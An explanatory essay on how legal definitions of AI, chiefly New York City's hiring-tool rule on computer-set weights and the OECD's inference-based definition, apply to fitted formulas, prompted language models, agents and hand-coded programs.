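# How legal definitions of AI based on learned weights apply to prompted models, agents and hand-coded systems

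## Learned weights, prompts, tools and written rules

A legal definition of artificial intelligence (AI) is the passage in a statute or regulation that determines which computer systems the law covers. Lawmakers have written many such definitions, which differ on what makes a system AI. Some depend on how the system was made. For example, the definition in New York City's rule on hiring software depends on whether a computer, rather than a person, chose which inputs the software uses and how much each one counts. Other definitions depend on what the system does with its input or what people do with its output.

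A test about numbers chosen by a computer suits the statistical models that banks and employers have long used. It is less clear how the test applies to a chatbot that a recruiter has told, in English, to rank CVs, or to a hand-coded program that contains a statistical model. Answering that requires some knowledge of where the numbers in these systems come from.

### Weights that a computer sets

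A model is a formula that turns inputs into an output such as a prediction. A weight, also called a parameter, is a number in the formula that fixes how much an input counts. Suppose an employer wants to predict how managers will rate a new hire after a year, using two inputs:

predicted rating = w₁ × years of experience + w₂ × test score

The employer has records of three past hires. Ana had one year of experience and a test score of 2, and earned a rating of 5. Ben had two years and a score of 1, and earned a 4. Cal had three years and a score of 3, and earned an 8.

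Nobody has to guess w₁ and w₂. A computer can find them by gradient descent, a procedure that Google's *Linear regression*, part of the company's online teaching material, breaks into a short loop. The computer calculates the error (the "loss") with the current weights, works out which direction of change would reduce it, moves the weights a little that way, and repeats until the error stops falling. A common error measure is the average of the squared misses. With both weights starting at zero and a step size of 0.03, the loop runs like this:

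| Stage | w₁ (experience) | w₂ (test) | Predictions for Ana, Ben, Cal (actual: 5, 4, 8) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 35 |
| After one step | 0.74 | 0.76 | 2.3, 2.2, 4.5 | 7.6 |
| After two steps | 1.08 | 1.11 | 3.3, 3.3, 6.6 | 1.8 |
| After a few hundred steps | 0.89 | 1.89 | 4.7, 3.7, 8.3 | 0.11 |

The error never reaches zero, because no pair of weights reproduces all three ratings exactly. But Google notes that for a formula this simple, the loop always ends at the lowest possible error. The final values, 0.89 and 1.89, are learned weights, which are numbers that a computer set by fitting a model to data.

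People still chose the two inputs, the past ratings to learn from and the error measure, and the computer supplied only the weights. Some fitting procedures can in effect choose the inputs too. Given fifty candidates, they set most of the weights to zero, which removes those inputs from the calculation.

Suppose a personnel manager instead sets the weights from long practice, giving one point for each year of experience and two for each test point. A program with these weights scores Ana, Ben and Cal at 5, 4 and 9. It ranks them in the same order as the fitted model, using the same arithmetic and nearly the same numbers. Someone who saw only the scores would struggle to tell which program had learned its weights. The programs differ in how they were developed, so applying a definition that depends on who set the weights requires evidence about development, which an employer who bought the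 software may not have.

### How a language model gets its weights

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, works on the same principle with far more weights. It is a neural network made of layers of connected nodes, and each weight is the strength of one connection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, such models learn their tasks from data, while conventional software follows instructions written by hand.

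Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the developer's software splits an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or chunks of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The software then adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next would have been more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. No one has to label the examples, because the correct next token is already in the text. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding reading of the EU AI Act, give next-token prediction as an example of "self-supervised learning".

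Post-training then turns this text predictor into something useful. Developers may train it further on examples chosen for a particular job, such as a large set of radiological images. They also use reinforcement learning, in which software rewards some outputs, penalises others, and adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. The rewards may be based on human raters' preferences or on automatic checks, such as whether a sum is correct or code runs.

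Computers set the weights in both pre-training and reinforcement learning, but pre-training adjusts them to predict text accurately, while reinforcement learning adjusts them to produce outputs that score well. This difference might matter to a lawyer if the statute's definition depends on whether a computer set the weights in order to make a prediction more accurate.

The result is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that people can use for many tasks. The term came out of Stanford in 2021, as Garcia and Tursman recount in a handbook of AI definitions from the policy group Aspen Digital. An employer or bank that uses such a model usually had no part in training it, and never sees the weights if the developer keeps them private, as many do.

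A model is also only one part of what customers use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, filters and web access. Two systems can behave differently even when their weights are identical. In 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations with the same weights, Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for the general public. Fable 5 has added safeguards that detect requests on topics such as cybersecurity and biology, and either block them or pass them to another model.

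### What a prompt changes

A prompt is the instructions and material that a model receives when someone uses it. A recruiter's prompt might contain a job description, twenty CVs, two examples of strong past candidates and a request for a ranking. The prompt can completely change the model's output without changing any of its stored weights. Researchers use the term "in-context learning" when examples or instructions in a prompt lead a model to handle a task in a new way.

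There is a complication, and it is an interesting one for anybody who wants to argue about who "set the weights". Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of a prompt is mathematically equal to a temporary change in weights. Their result concerns the transformer block, the repeating unit of modern language models. An attention layer first combines the current token with the rest of the prompt, and a layer with a weight matrix W then processes the result. Write a for the attention layer's output when the prompt is missing, and a′ for its output when the prompt is there. Removing the prompt and adding the following patch to W gives exactly the same output:

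ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

For example, let W be 2 and a be 3. If the prompt raises a to 4.5, the layer outputs 2 × 4.5 = 9. The formula gives a patch of 2 × 1.5 / 3 = 1. Adding this to W gives a weight of 3, so the patched model also outputs 3 × 3 = 9 without the prompt. A follow-up, *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025), extended the theory to newer designs. With both text and images as context, a patched version of Google's Gemma 3 produced the same tokens without the context as the original model did with it.

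It seems a stretch for a lawyer to say that writing a prompt amounts to setting weights. Dherin and colleagues stress that the hardware never performs the patched computation. The patch is different for each token, and no trace of it remains in the model once the prompt is gone. They also show that a series of these patches can take the form of gradient descent, the procedure that fitted the hiring model, but concede that this is partly a matter of algebra, since any series of additive changes can take that form. Still, the result undermines the idea that prompting is superficial compared with training, because a prompt can change a model's behaviour as much as some changes of weights would. A definition based only on stored weights will therefore miss a good part of what determines the output.

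### Agents and rule-based programs

An agent is a system in which a model chooses a series of steps and carries them out with software tools. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a database search or an e-mail account, and outputs a request to use one of them. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the model runs again on the longer prompt. This continues until the model outputs a final answer or something stops it. Engineers call the surrounding code "scaffolding".

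Prompts have a maximum length, so long tasks need somewhere else to keep information. One solution is a file of notes that the model writes as it works and the software loads into a later prompt. Anthropic describes a version of its Claude model that played the video game Pokémon this way, keeping maps of explored areas and running tallies over thousands of game steps. After each reset of the prompt, the model continued playing from its notes.

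An agent with a notes file can behave quite differently in its second month than in its first, although no weight has moved. Whether that counts as learning is a live question under the EU AI Act, which mentions "adaptiveness", meaning a capacity to change behaviour by self-learning while in use. (Developers can also retrain a model after release on what they have seen of its use. That does change the weights.)

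A rule-based program, in which a person writes every instruction, is at the other end of the range. The classic case is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a therapist. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a legal survey by Weitzel, describes how ELIZA scanned the user's message for keywords and gave a scripted reply. The word "mother" brought up "Tell me more about your family." If no keyword appeared, the program might reply "please go on". The script fitted on a page and a half, yet ELIZA convinced many people that it was intelligent, including some who knew it was a program.

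Some definitions of AI can include programs built from written rules. The European Commission treats early medical expert systems as AI because they draw conclusions about a patient's symptoms from knowledge that doctors supplied. It excludes software that only follows fixed instructions, such as a database search for everyone who bought a product last month. Real programs also combine written rules with learned models. For example, a program with a few hundred hand-written rules may get a fraud score from a learned model and treat it like any other input.

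### What a legal definition does

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) separates four questions about a regulation's scope: what it covers, whom it binds, where it applies and when it applies. A definition of AI helps answer the first question, and other clauses address the rest. A system that meets the definition may still create no duties for anyone, because most AI laws apply a second test before imposing any.

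The EU AI Act bans certain practices, regulates high-risk AI systems and imposes transparency rules on a limited set of others. According to the European Commission, the vast majority of systems that meet the Act's definition of AI face no requirements under it. The Commission lists a spam filter that learned from labelled e-mails as one example of an AI system, and an ordinary filter of this kind does not appear to trigger any duty under the Act.

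The second test varies from law to law. It may depend on the risk, the use, or the type of decision ("consequential decision" is a common phrase in American drafting). It may also depend on size, as in the EU, which identifies the largest models by the amount of computation used to train them. Laws also sort people by role, usually into those who develop a system and those who deploy it. Garcia and Tursman argue in their handbook that these companion terms often matter more than the definition of AI in determining what a law covers. If one firm uses a language model to rank applicants and another uses the same model to draft birthday greetings, the definition of AI treats both firms alike, but a second test based on use can put duties on only the first.

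A legal definition of AI is over-inclusive if it covers things the law has no reason to regulate. Weitzel examined one hundred definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions used wording that would treat a dollar-store calculator as AI. A definition is under-inclusive if it leaves out things the law was meant to cover. In Schuett's example, a definition that requires a system to achieve its goals would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, even though regulators should worry about such a car.

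How much over-inclusion matters depends on the second test. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021), by teachers of AI at Germany's Deggendorf Institute of Technology, objected that the first draft of the EU's AI Act would label almost all software as AI. Schuett, in a later revision of the 2019 paper, was less troubled by the draft, calling its definition an "empty shell" and arguing that the real limits came from the annexes, which listed technical approaches and high-risk uses. Schuett has the stronger argument as far as duties go, although a firm still has to pay somebody to establish that it has none. Under-inclusion is harder to fix, because a system outside the definition never reaches the second test, however risky it is. Only laws that apply regardless of the technology, such as those against discrimination, still cover it.

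Schuett also sorts possible definitions by whether they are based on the technique used to make a system, its use, or its capabilities, and rates those based on technique highly for precision because it is easy to tell which technique a developer used. The hiring example gives some reason to doubt this. A fitted formula and a hand-written one can be nearly indistinguishable from outside, and a prompted model combines weights that a computer set years ago with instructions that a recruiter typed this morning.

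Current laws use three kinds of definition. New York City's learned-weighting definition depends on whether a computer chose the inputs and their relative importance in order to predict or classify more accurately. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the EU AI Act use an inference-based definition, which depends on whether a system infers from its input how to generate outputs. Colorado's 2026 law and California's privacy rules use a decision-based definition, which depends on whether a computed output feeds into a decision about a person, whatever kind of system produced it. Four examples help test what each definition covers: a credit scorecard, which awards points for a borrower's characteristics and adds them up; a language model prompted to rank job applicants; an agent with tools and a memory; and a hand-coded program with a learned component inside.

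## New York City's hiring rule and its test of computer-set weights

The clearest learned-weighting definition comes from New York City, which regulates the software that employers use to screen people for jobs and promotions. The statute, *Local Law 144 of 2021*, is broadly worded. In April 2023 the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, adopted a rule defining the statute's terms. The test of whether a computer set the weights appears only in that rule.

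Under the statute, an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" (AEDT) only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. In one of the department's examples, a tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, which gives women an "impact ratio" of 0.979. This law doesn't require an employer to act on a low ratio, although discrimination law might. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

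A firm whose software falls outside the definition therefore saves the cost of an audit and some paperwork, but its applicants lose the chance to find out how the software treats people of their sex and race.

### Four undefined terms

The Council defined an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) as a computational process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". A process counts only if it issues "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, that the employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

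The Council did not define any of the four technical terms. "Data analytics" is the loosest, since people use it for anything from a neural network to a bar chart. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, used the phrase in a comment on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the city's web page for the rule. The hospital system had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 jobs in one financial year, about 29 for each, and said it needed data analytics to process them. It did not explain whether that meant a fitted model or a few filters, and either might count under the statute's wording alone.

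"Derived from" refers to a program's origin, so the statute doesn't require a system to keep learning while in use. A model is still derived from machine learning even if nobody has changed its weights for years.

The Council also excluded any tool that does not support or replace discretionary decisions "and that does not materially impact natural persons". Its examples include junk e-mail filters, calculators and spreadsheets. A spreadsheet that ranks job applicants does support a decision, so its owner can't safely assume that it is exempt.

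### What the computer has to choose

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* defines the four terms together as a group of "mathematical, computer-based techniques" that pass two tests.

First, the techniques must generate a prediction or a classification. A prediction is an expected outcome, such as a candidate's likelihood of success in the job. A classification assigns someone to a group, such as one based on skills or aptitude. Most software that scores or sorts applicants would meet this requirement.

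The other test concerns learned weights. A computer must "at least in part" identify the model's inputs, their relative importance and, if applicable, its other parameters, and must do so "in order to improve the accuracy of the prediction or classification".

The small hiring model fitted to the records of Ana, Ben and Cal meets the rule's test because a computer set its weights by reducing the error in its predictions. The personnel manager's program ranks the three people in the same order, but the rule doesn't cover it because no computer chose its weights. If two employers used these programs in the same way, only the one using the fitted model would need an audit.

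Even the fitted model may not meet the test, because people chose its two inputs and the computer supplied only the weights. It is unclear whether a computer must identify both the inputs and their importance, or whether one is enough. Data & Society, a research institute, raised this problem in a January 2023 letter, which the department published in *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023). The institute pointed out that CVs are fairly standard documents, so developers have usually settled the inputs before any machine learning begins. It warned that common hiring tools could fall outside the rule for this reason, and suggested deleting the test or changing "and" to "or".

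The department did neither. It added "if applicable" only to "other parameters", so a software vendor's lawyer could argue that the inputs and their importance are both required.

The text is open to dispute, but the broader reading still seems better. "At least in part" fits a process in which people pick the candidate inputs and a computer sets their weights. The strict reading would also exclude most ordinary regression, the textbook case of statistical modelling, a term the Council put in the statute. Some fitting procedures also help identify the inputs, because they give many of the candidates a weight of zero.

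The phrase "at least in part" also matters for software that employers can adjust. Data & Society noted that a hiring manager may set some of the weights by hand. If a computer set forty weights and a manager then changed five, the computer still set part of the relative importance, so a vendor can't take a product out of the rule by adding a few manual controls.

The words about accuracy describe a purpose, so a tool that works badly can still qualify. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told the department about an audit of two products that infer personality from CVs and online profiles. One of them, Crystal, frequently produced a different personality profile when the same CV was submitted as a PDF instead of plain text. If a computer set such a product's weights to improve its predictions, poor predictions do not exempt it. The rule therefore avoids a problem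 Schuett described, in which a definition that requires a system to succeed excludes faulty systems.

The rule is less clear about which prediction has to become more accurate. A model built for hiring is trained to make the same prediction that employers use it for. A language model's developer sets most of its weights to predict text, so the rule is harder to apply when a recruiter prompts the model to rank candidates.

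An FAQ that the City of New York issued in June 2023 does little to clarify the rule. It describes techniques used to "identify the inputs, the relative importance of the identified inputs, and any other parameters". Read alone, this is vaguer than the rule because it doesn't mention a computer, and stricter because it omits "at least in part". However, the FAQ offers only general guidance and refers readers to the rule for more.

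### How the wording changed

The department published two drafts before the final rule. Both defined machine learning the same way, and the December 2022 change was to the test of how an employer uses the output. Accounts of the drafting can give the mistaken impression that the definition tightened that December and loosened in April 2023.

| | September 2022 draft | December 2022 draft | April 2023 final rule |
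|---|---|---|---|
| What a computer identifies, at least in part | Inputs, their relative importance and other parameters | Same | Inputs, their relative importance and, "if applicable", other parameters |
| Refinement by cross-validation, or with training and testing data | Required | Required | Not required |
| Using the output against other conclusions | To "overrule or modify" them | To "overrule" them | To "overrule" them |

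Cross-validation checks whether a model works on records that were not used to fit it. An analyst might split the records into five parts, fit the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. A simpler version splits the records once, into training data and testing data.

The requirement made a quality check part of the definition, which may have looked harmless because careful developers run such checks anyway. But the model for Ana, Ben and Cal used all three records to find its weights and held none back for testing. It would probably have fallen outside the definition in the December draft, which appears in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules*. A vendor could therefore have avoided an audit by testing its product less.

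ForHumanity, a charity that writes audit criteria for AI, made a similar complaint. It told the department that the definition encouraged vendors to make their tools less sophisticated, and that its own research showed vendors were already using the wording to avoid the law. It gave no figures for this.

The department removed the requirement in April and said it had changed the definition "to expand its scope". The added phrase "if applicable" also expands the scope, but by less. Under the drafts, the owner of a simple formula with no parameters apart from its weights could have argued that the definition did not cover it, because the computer had no "other parameters" to identify.

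Several groups had asked the department to go much further. BABL AI, a firm that audits algorithms, wanted it to delete the whole definition. The firm argued that a tool can discriminate without trained parameters, and had made a video showing how to design a simple algorithm that avoids the rule. Credo AI, which sells software for AI governance, gave the example of a program that counts the keywords shared by a CV and a job description and uses the total as a score of fit. The definition would not cover that program, because nobody trained it on data. Both firms stood to gain customers from a wider rule, but their examples are sound. Data & Society, a non-profit, also argued that a tool should be judged by whether its results show bias, and that how somebody built it is "largely irrelevant".

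The final rule doesn't cover Credo AI's keyword counter. Dropping cross-validation from the definition makes no difference, because a person decided that every keyword counts for one point. A version that gives rare words more weight, as search software often does, might be covered. A computer sets those weights by applying a formula to the whole set of documents, so the dispute would be over whether it does so to improve accuracy. I would not expect an employer to know which version it had bought, although the rule's result depends on it.

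Other commenters wanted a narrower law. On the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's web page, Mike Fetzer asked the department to adopt the definition of AI that Congress enacted in 2020, which covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. He also wanted to strike "statistical modelling" and "data analytics" from the law, to keep the focus on AI and machine learning. The department could not do that by rule because the Council had put both terms in the statute. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for an exemption for software that searches CVs for skills or experience, and for a much narrower test of how employers use a tool's output. It did not ask for changes to the definition of machine learning.

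### Simplified output and the weight an employer gives it

A program with learned weights is an AEDT only if it also produces "simplified output", which the department defined as a prediction or classification of the kind described above. This output can be a score, tag, recommendation or ranking. The output of tools that translate or transcribe existing text does not count. A speech-recognition program that transcribes a video interview has many learned weights, but the rule does not cover it unless it also rates the candidate.

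The department's examples of simplified output include categorising a CV "based on key words" and ranking candidates by how well their cover letters match the job description. However, a keyword filter is covered only if it derives from a technique in which a computer helped to set the weights.

The remaining question is whether the output substantially assists or replaces somebody's discretion. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's final rule, it does so only if the employer:

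- relies solely on the output, with no other factors considered;
- uses it as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other; or
- uses it to overrule conclusions that came from other factors, including human judgement.

A computer sets the model's weights during development, and the employer separately decides how much weight to give the resulting score. The same software can therefore be an AEDT at one company but not at another.

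Data & Society tested the weight criterion with hypothetical numbers. If a tool's score counts for 20% of a decision and eight other factors count for 10% each, the rule applies because the score outweighs each of the other factors, even though together they make up 80% of the decision. If the score counts for 49% and an interview for 51%, the rule doesn't apply, although the score has far more influence than in the first case. The rule also doesn't apply if each counts for 50%, because the score must weigh more than any other factor.

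Credo AI told the department that very few organisations measure how much a tool's output contributes to a human decision. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, predicted that employers would describe every decision as holistic, with no dominant factor. BABL AI described interview software that shows a recruiter a computed personality score on the same screen as the candidate's other details, or one click away. The employer can then say that the score was neither the only factor nor the main one, and that it did not override a human decision.

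The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, thought the December deletion of "or modify" made this worse. It feared that employers would call a tool's outputs "recommendations" and have staff rubber-stamp them. The department had said the December revision was meant to keep the definition of an AEDT "focused". ADP, a large payroll and human-resources company, had welcomed even the first draft's test because it did not cover "supplemental uses of machine learning technology".

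The critics are right about most cases, but early screening is an exception. If a tool cuts a thousand applications to fifty and nobody reads the rest, the score is the only factor for the 950 people rejected. In the department's own example, a tool that screens CVs and schedules interviews needs an audit even though the employer does not use it for the final decision. TruEra, which makes software for testing AI models, doubted that the rule clearly covered a tool that shortens a pile of CVs for a hiring manager. Its doubt is more persuasive when the tool only sorts the CVs and a recruiter can still open every one.

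According to the FAQ, the law protects only people who have applied for a specific position and employees up for promotion. An employer therefore doesn't need an audit to use the same model to search a CV bank or decide whom to invite to apply.

Employers who want to avoid the rule will probably find the test of use easier to exploit than the test of learned weights. They may only need to add a sentence to their hiring policy saying that recruiters consider the score alongside everything else, whereas getting around the test of learned weights means finding or building a tool with hand-set weights.

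### Few copies elsewhere

Two California bills use wording similar to the New York City statute's, but neither includes the rule's test of whether a computer identified the inputs and their importance. Assembly Bill 302, enacted in 2023, ordered an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state government. Its definition of such a system uses the statute's list of machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics and AI, and also refers to "simplified output". Senate Bill 7, on automated decisions at work, used similar language, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2025.

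Few jurisdictions, if any, seem to have copied the test of computer-set weights, and several states have built on the OECD's wording instead. The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection in January 2023 that Local Law 144 was already informing bills in New York State (A567) and New Jersey (A4909), but a bill can adopt the idea of a bias audit without copying the law's definition. The federal definition that Fetzer recommended doesn't mention the relative importance of inputs.

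### What enforcement shows about the definition

The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. In *Null Compliance* (2024), the best-known academic study of compliance, Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the documents that a job applicant should be able to find. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices of AEDT use from 13.

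An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may use no such software, or may have decided that its software is not an AEDT. Outsiders can't tell which, so the study's figure of about 5% can't be read as a compliance rate. Wright and colleagues chose their title because a missing posting does not establish a violation.

Enforcement has been weak too. The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work in December 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a vendor's guide, reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy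 of the department's compliance reviews. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the department did little proactive enforcement and has agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations.

The gap between 17 and one is good evidence that the department was missing problems, but poor evidence about the definition. The 17 instances may not be 17 separate companies, the problems were only "potential", and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate. The count also doesn't show how many employers had decided that the law didn't cover their tools, or whether they were right. To find that out, an investigator would need the vendor's records of how it set the weights and the employer's records of how recruiters used the scores.

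Those records are kept in different places. According to the City of New York's FAQ, the employer, not the vendor, is responsible for ensuring that an audit takes place. But the vendor may be the only one who knows whether a computer set the weights. An employer that can't find out has to choose between paying for an audit it may not need and risking a fine.

Rulings could settle some of these doubts, but no published ones seem to apply the wording. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the city's main page on the law, links to the statute, the rule, the FAQ and recordings of three public meetings, but not to any decisions. That may change as the department gains resources. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, describes a department with more money, more staff, a new Research and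 Analytics Division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools now.

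## The OECD definition and the US state laws built on it

Most American legislatures that define AI have borrowed their definition from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental AI standard. The definition does not mention who set a model's weights. The recommendation is not binding, but its definition matters because lawmakers copy it. The EU's AI Act, for example, contains an adapted version.

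*Defining Technologies of our Time*, the Aspen Digital handbook (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), traces almost every legal definition of AI now in force or proposed to one of four sources: the OECD definition, the US defence authorisation act for 2019, the EU AI Act's definition of general-purpose AI, and the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill in Congress about automated decisions. New York City's test of whether a computer set the weights is not one of the four, which is consistent with how few legislatures have copied it.

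### The 2019 and 2023 texts

The OECD rewrote its definition on 8 November 2023. Some writers date the new wording to 2024, because the OECD revised other parts of the recommendation in May of that year.

| Part of the definition | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | Same |
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
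| What the system does | It "can" make the outputs | It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate" them |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| What the outputs affect | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Behaviour in use | "varying levels of autonomy" | Systems vary in "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

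The 2019 wording on objectives suits a program built for a stated purpose, such as predicting how managers will rate a new hire, better than it suits a chatbot. In a post explaining the changes, the OECD pointed out that developers do not explicitly program the objectives of a system like ChatGPT, which acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The post's other example is a self-driving car that is programmed to obey traffic rules and has an implicit objective of protecting lives. Under the new text, a developer cannot avoid the definition by arguing that no human defined the system's objectives.

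In *OECD Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Aspen Digital handbook, Custis thinks the change helps with agents, whose objectives may not come directly from a person. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, wrote the handbook's entry on the 2023 text and is much more critical of it. Mitchell questions what an implicit objective is. If someone tells a robot to make a sandwich, the robot may set itself the objective of getting bread out of the refrigerator, but a person still chose the goal. Mitchell also objects that the new wording leaves out the humans who build these systems.

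The argument about objectives hardly affects a law's scope. People write nearly every program for some purpose, so the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives" excludes almost nothing.

The OECD added "content" to make clear that the recommendation covers generative AI, but it regards content as technically a subset of predictions, recommendations and decisions. A good argument for this view is that a language model produces text by predicting tokens. The words "such as" probably widened the definition more than "content" did, because the 2019 list of outputs was closed and the 2023 list only gives examples.

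The last sentence describes how AI systems differ in autonomy and adaptiveness, and sets no requirement. The OECD's examples of adaptive systems include voice recognition that adjusts to its user, but a model whose weights never change after release can still be an AI system. The definition therefore relies mainly on "infers" to separate AI from other software.

### What it means to infer

In machine learning, "inference" usually means running a model. The OECD explained its use of the term similarly, saying that a system infers how to generate outputs when it passes its input "through one or more models and underlying algorithms". The post describes one example, a neural network that recognises objects in images, as "a parameterised algebraic expression" made of additions, multiplications and certain nonlinear operations.

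The two hiring programs are also algebraic expressions with parameters, and they differ only in the numbers. If running the fitted model is inference, it is hard to see why running the personnel manager's program is not. New York City's rule distinguishes the programs by who chose the numbers, but the OECD's account of inference gives no reason to do so. They could be separated under that account only by denying that a formula written by hand is a "model", a word that the OECD definition doesn't contain.

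Other parts of the post also suggest that hand-written knowledge counts. It includes "rules and data", which humans or machines may provide, among a system's inputs, and it lists human-specified rules as one source of implicit objectives. The post says it may not reflect the OECD's official views, so it is useful evidence of what the drafters meant but not an authoritative ruling. It also says that applying such a short definition depends on "complex and technical considerations". The OECD (2024) followed the post in March with an explanatory memorandum meant to clarify the definition and keep it technically sound.

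The argument for a narrower reading depends on the words "how to". The personnel manager decided how to generate a score before anyone ran the program, so the program had no method to infer. The fitted model's method, by contrast, came from data. This reading excludes calculators and payroll software, as most people would want, and also excludes a good deal of hand-coded decision software.

California's legislative record offers some support for this. In April 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reviewed a bill to put a single definition of AI into the state's code. Its analysis, *AB 2885* (2024), broke the OECD-style definition into seven components, including inference. The committee wrote that model inference "fundamentally separates AI from non-AI computer functions", and described a model as something a machine-learning tool develops during training.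 Nobody trained the personnel manager's program, so on this account it performs no inference.

However, the same analysis describes AI as "not fundamentally different from other computer functions" and attributes its novelty to how people apply it. A committee analysis is not law, but California courts sometimes consult one when a statute is ambiguous, and both sides could quote this one.

The handbook's contributors disagree too. Mitchell argues that rule-based systems such as ELIZA and SYSTRAN, an early translation program, don't infer in either the technical or the everyday sense, so the definition misses technology that people have long called AI. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who wrote the entry on Colorado's 2024 act, instead reads a nearly identical sentence as covering any system with inferential capabilities, "whether rule-based, statistical, or driven by machine learning".

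Mitchell also thinks the definition covers too much, and gives the example of a traditional weather forecasting system. It takes in temperatures, pressures and wind speeds, applies equations from physics and predicts the weather, which influences whether people wear a coat. This complaint is hard to reconcile with the one about ELIZA, because scientists supplied the forecasting system's equations just as a programmer supplied ELIZA's script. If the forecasting system infers its outputs, Mitchell needs another reason to say that ELIZA does not.

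Chowdhury's reading is closer to what the OECD seems to have meant. But a firm whose program contains only hand-written rules can reasonably argue that it is not using AI, and no court appears to have settled the question.

### Two federal definitions

Congress has enacted two definitions of AI that remain in use, and both refer to learning more directly than the OECD does.

The newer one, from 2020, is the definition that Mike Fetzer asked New York City to adopt. It appears in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), at 15 USC 9401. It opens with the OECD's 2019 sentence, almost unchanged, and then lists three things that AI systems do with inputs from machines and humans:

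- perceive their surroundings, whether real or virtual;
- turn "such perceptions into models" by automated analysis; and
- use "model inference" to come up with possible actions or information.

The second step comes close to a test of learned weights. A computer that fits a formula to the records of Ana, Ben and Cal turns those records into a model automatically. The personnel manager's program uses a formula that a person worked out from experience, so it would fall outside the definition if the law requires all three steps.

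There are two reasons to hesitate. First, "perceptions" is an odd word for a table of past hires. It better describes what a robot senses as it moves around a room and builds a map, and that robot does its automatic modelling in use, no matter who set its weights. Second, the same section defines machine learning as "an application of artificial intelligence" in which systems learn "without being explicitly programmed", so Congress presumably thought AI had other applications.

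The federal text kept "human-defined objectives" and the closed list of outputs, so people can still make the old arguments about whether it covers chatbots. Walker, the legal scholar who wrote the handbook's entry on this definition, thinks it can cover generative AI because predictive models underlie the generation of content. Walker still wants Congress to update it, partly because leaving out the word "generate" makes a narrower reading easier.

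The older definition comes from the defence authorisation act for 2019, which the handbook of Cavello and colleagues reproduces. It gives five alternatives, and a system needs to meet only one. The first includes any artificial system that can "learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to data sets". The same item also covers systems that handle unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", whether or not they learn. The remaining items cover systems that:

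- solve tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition or action;
- are meant to think or act like a human;
- use techniques, including machine learning, to approximate a cognitive task; or
- are meant to act rationally.

Learning is therefore enough to make a system AI under this definition, but it isn't necessary. The phrase "can learn" differs from New York City's "derived from", which concerns a program's origin. A language model with fixed weights might no longer "learn from experience" in the sense Congress had in mind, but it would still qualify under the fourth alternative as a product of machine learning.

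Walker notes that a 2022 statute on government AI and a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office still refer to the 2019 wording despite the later attempt to replace it, and considers this a mistake. The 2019 definition's five alternatives are so broad that the choice between the two texts will rarely matter for a modern machine-learning system. It could matter for a rule-based system, which may not meet the 2020 text's requirement of automated modelling but can qualify under the 2019 text by solving a task that requires human-like planning.

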